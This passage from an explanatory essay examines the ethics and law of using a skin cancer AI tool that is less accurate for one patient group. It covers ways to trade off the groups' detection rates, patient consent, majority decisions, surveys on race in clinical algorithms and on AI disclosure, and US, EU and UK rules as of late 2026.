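A hospital can narrow some gaps without a new model. If the tool gives lower scores to sick people in B, the hospital could lower the score at which it flags people in that group. Suppose this raised sensitivity there from 70% to 80% and the false positive rate from 10% to 20%. The tool would find one more cancer, but it would also flag 99 more of the 990 healthy people in B. Whether that is worth it depends on what follows a flag, since a second look at a mole is a much smaller burden than surgery. This remedy also requires data on which group each patient belongs to.

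### When one group's gain is another's loss

If a hospital's doctors find 80% of cancers in both groups and the hospital can't treat the groups differently, it faces a conflict. Offering the tool to everyone would find nine more cancers in A but one fewer in B. The argument from overall benefit is that the hospital should offer it, because the total found would rise from 80 to 88.

However, that advantage comes entirely from A being larger. For people with cancer, the tool raises the chance of detection by ten percentage points in A and lowers it by ten in B. If each group had 5,000 people, the tool would find 45 cancers in A and 35 in B, the same total as the doctors. The philosopher John Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning because it adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. A patient in B whose cancer the tool misses does not benefit from the nine extra cancers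 it detects in A.

A defender of overall benefit can reply that the nine are individuals too. Each would have a cancer missed if the hospital kept the doctors, and it is hard to explain to them why one other person's diagnosis should count for more than all of theirs.

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if the person who receives it is worse off. If people in B are poorer or sicker than people in A, a missed cancer in B could count as, say, two or three missed in A. That would not change the decision here, because one more missed cancer in B would have to count for more than nine more found in A. On a stricter view, only the worst-served group's results matter. This favors withholding the tool, because B's detection rate would be 80% without it and 70% with it. If doctors find only 60% in B, both views favor offering the tool, since it helps the group that was doing worse.

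Equality gives a weaker reason to withhold the tool when the hospital can keep the doctors for B. Taking the tool away from A would then be levelling down, because A would lose nine diagnoses and B would gain none. People who object to separate arrangements can reply that patients in B might feel the hospital had kept the new technology for others, and that the tool might keep improving on A's data while B's care did not improve. These are serious concerns, but a hospital could address them by explaining its reasons and paying for research on B. If it withheld the tool anyway, patients in A would lose diagnoses because of a problem that the hospital could solve in other ways.

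### Letting each patient decide

Individual consent could avoid some of this conflict. The hospital could tell a patient in B that the tool finds 70% of cancers in people like her and that the hospital's doctors find 80%. She might choose the tool anyway, because she could have her result today instead of in two months. She would then be accepting the extra risk for herself, in exchange for a faster result.

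This works only if she learns how accurate both the doctors and the tool are. Suppose doctors find 60% of cancers in B, and the hospital says only that the tool finds 90% in A and 70% in B. If 40% of people in B refuse the tool and see a doctor instead, the hospital will find an average of 6.6 of every 10 cancers in B rather than 7. If doctors find 80%, the same refusals will raise the number to 7.4. Telling people about the gap can therefore lead them to better or worse care, depending on the doctors' accuracy, which they may never be told.

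Some tools are also used before patients can refuse them. The American algorithm that underestimated the severity of Black patients' illnesses selected people for extra help based on their records. Patients it passed over may never have known the program existed. Someone therefore has to decide for all patients whether to use tools like this.

A patient's agreement to use a less accurate tool also does not mean the hospital has done enough. Someone who accepts the tool because the dermatologist has no appointments for 50 days has not agreed that the wait is reasonable.

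### Can a majority accept a risk for a minority?

In the example, nine in ten people are in A and would gain from the tool, so a poll could find that most people would accept it despite the gap. A hospital could cite that poll as good evidence that people in A want the tool for themselves, but not as consent on behalf of people in B, whose risk would go up.

Majority decisions still have some merit. Public health services often make choices that leave some patients worse off, such as closing a small hospital to pay for a larger one. If every affected group had a veto, services could hardly change. People may also accept a decision that goes against them because they expect to benefit from others. Patients with dark skin have less reason to expect this, since skin classifiers and pulse oximeters may both be less accurate for them.

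Another defense is that people would accept the tool if they didn't yet know which group they would be in. Each would have a 90% chance of being in A, so the tool would raise their chance of having a cancer found from 80% to 88%, and a self-interested person would accept it. But real patients in B never had a 90% chance of being in A. Saying that they might have agreed to the tool without knowing their group does little to answer their complaint about the risk they face now.

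Refusals can also mislead a hospital. If doctors find only 60% of cancers in B, the tool is better for everyone, but many people in A might still oppose it because the gap seems unfair. If the hospital rejected the tool for that reason, it would miss nine more cancers in A and one more in B, the group they meant to protect. A person who loses nothing when others use a tool is entitled to refuse it for herself, but she needs a further reason to deny it to them, such as evidence that the hospital would close its dermatology clinic or that the developer would stop improving the tool. The hospital can investigate these predictions, in which people in B have the most at stake.

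This is a good reason to ask the affected group separately, and before deployment. In KFF's podcast episode *AI in Health Care* (2026), the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argues that the communities a tool is meant to serve should help shape how AI is governed, alongside regulators and review boards. Consultation can reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy figures, such as patients who can't get to the clinic where the doctors work. But people in B will disagree with each other too. If 60% of them would refuse the tool, the other 40% may still prefer it to a long wait. Letting each patient choose, where possible, is therefore much better than even a fair vote within B.

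### What the public says about remedies

Remedies that treat groups differently often require using race or skin tone in the decision. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* reports a September 2024 YouGov survey of 1,750 US adults, in which 79.8% preferred that their doctor use all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted race left out. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked whether a provider should tell patients when AI makes a diagnosis. The table shows the answers to both questions by group.

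| Group | Wanted doctors to leave race out of health decisions | Wanted providers to tell them if AI makes a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| White | 17.1% | 86% |
| Asian | 17.2% | 83% |
| Hispanic | 30.4% | 72% |
| Black | 28.8% | 64% |
| All adults | 20.1% | 81% |

Most people in every group were willing to have doctors consider race. The wording probably increased support, since few people want their doctor to ignore "available information". Opinion was more divided on a blunter statement, that there are no circumstances in which a doctor should use the respondent's race in clinical care. About half (49.7%) disagreed, 22.0% agreed, and more than a quarter did neither.

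Fewer respondents objected when given a concrete example. Only 8.8% were uncomfortable with a hypothetical algorithm using race to predict cancer risk, while 22.3% were uncomfortable with it using zip code and 39.3% with it using income. Developers who replace race with these measures may therefore not make patients any more comfortable.

Whether doctors discuss their use of race matters a great deal. Only 8.3% of respondents were uncomfortable with the use of race if doctors discussed how and why they were using it, compared with 31.3% if doctors used it without asking. Yet only 8.6% said anyone had ever told them their race was used in a medical decision. The survey questions didn't specify whether using race would make an algorithm more accurate for any group, and the survey left out people who don't use the internet or don't understand English well. The paper also cautions that patients'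 preferences aren't enough to justify including or excluding race, and that accuracy, equity and outcomes matter too.

Patients want to know about AI as well. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of adults think it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them if AI is used in their care. Another 16% think it somewhat important, and 7% not too or not at all important. The demand is strongest for medical tasks. While 81% want to know if AI analyzes their scans and 80% if it explains their lab results, only 56% want to know if it schedules their appointments.

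In Pew's survey, Black adults were the least likely to want providers to tell them about AI in diagnosis, with 18% saying no and 15% unsure. This complicates the case for disclosure as a remedy, because Black patients are among the people an accuracy gap is most likely to affect. But Pew asked about the use of AI and didn't mention accuracy. Patients might care that a tool misses more disease in people like them even if they don't care whether software helped read their scans.

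Telling patients that a hospital uses AI would meet only part of the demand. In the same survey, 53% thought they had little or no say in whether providers use AI in their care. Overall, 63% wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Many people also don't know whether AI has already been used in their care. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that 16% said a provider had used it, 37% said none had, and 46% weren't sure. Of those who said a provider had, 22% understood very or extremely well how it was used.

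Human oversight also has wide support as a remedy. In Pew's October report, as Yam and colleagues describe, about half of adults or more were open to AI analyzing scans and explaining test results if a human reviewed its work. They were much less keen on AI making diagnoses alone. None of these questions covered which remedy people would choose for a known accuracy gap, such as a warning, a second opinion or a better tool.

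### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or Britain expressly requires a hospital to tell patients that a tool is less accurate for people like them, though some require hospitals or developers to look for such problems.

The most direct US duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and paper flowcharts. The rule also requires hospitals and other covered organizations to make ongoing, reasonable efforts to identify risky uses of these tools, and then to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. An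 app that someone downloads at home would often fall outside the rule, because its developer may receive no federal health money.

A court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only to the extent that they covered gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the section on decision support tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

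It is less clear whether an unintended accuracy gap counts as discrimination. Lawyers say a policy has a "disparate impact" when it unintentionally harms one group more than another, which describes most accuracy gaps. On July 23, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older ban on discrimination by race, color or national origin. HHS will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

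LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* describes Section 1557 as also following a disparate-impact model, and Harvard's Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation (CHLPI, 2025) reports that patients have brought such claims under it. A hospital therefore can't assume that an unintended gap is lawful, though a patient who sues over one may not win.

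The duty to identify risks applies only to tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. This limit matters for skin cancer tools because a classifier that uses only a photograph has no such input in the ordinary sense, even though the photograph shows the patient's skin. However, HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter sent ten days before the change of administration, gives pulse oximeters as an example of a tool that may require efforts to identify risks. Pulse oximeters don't take a patient's race as an input either, which suggests that the office read the duty broadly at the time.

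The letter's examples resemble the options a hospital has for any tool that is less accurate for some groups. For pulse oximeters, it suggests keeping the device but training staff to consider other signs of breathing trouble in patients of color. For an equation that estimated kidney function differently for Black patients and led to fewer specialist referrals, it suggests switching to a version that doesn't adjust for race. Telling patients that a risky tool is being used is one of the measures the letter says a hospital *may* take. The office is generally likely to demand more of large hospitals than of small practices.

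These rules could make it legally risky to offer a tool to one group only. An accuracy gap is usually unintended, but offering a tool to White patients and not to Black patients would be deliberate. A hospital might defend this on medical grounds, with evidence that its doctors were more accurate than the tool for the patients it excluded. It would face less legal risk if it gave everyone access to both the tool and a doctor, and explained which works better for whom.

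American hospitals will soon have less information for making such decisions. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. These include the tool's training data, validation, performance and known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new federal rule eliminates these "model cards". The rule came out on October 28. Most of it takes effect 60 days later and the rest on January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Patients won't lose a warning, because the cards were for hospitals and clinicians. But the civil rights office had suggested asking vendors about a tool's inputs as one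 way to identify risks, and hospitals will have to negotiate for some of that information.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI tools that count as medical devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers report how well a device performs in relevant subgroups, such as by sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance isn't binding, and these recommendations are for manufacturers. A hospital can still ask for the subgroup results before it buys a device, and be cautious if the manufacturer doesn't provide them.

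The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Developers will have to use sufficiently representative data and, where appropriate, tell the organizations using a system how accurate it is for specific groups. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027, for uses such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the accuracy figures will go to hospitals. For some systems, including those used for triage, hospitals will have to tell patients that they are using AI, but not how well it works for people like them.

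Britain's medicines and devices regulator set up a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on rules for AI in health care. The commission can recommend that hospitals disclose accuracy gaps, but it can't require them to.

General consent law may already require more than any of these AI rules. Under the UK Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. If a clinic knows that its tool finds 70% of cancers in a patient's demographic group and that its doctors find 80%, the patient could argue that the difference is significant. That argument would be much harder to make if the clinic had never measured the gap, which gives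 clinics a reason not to measure it.
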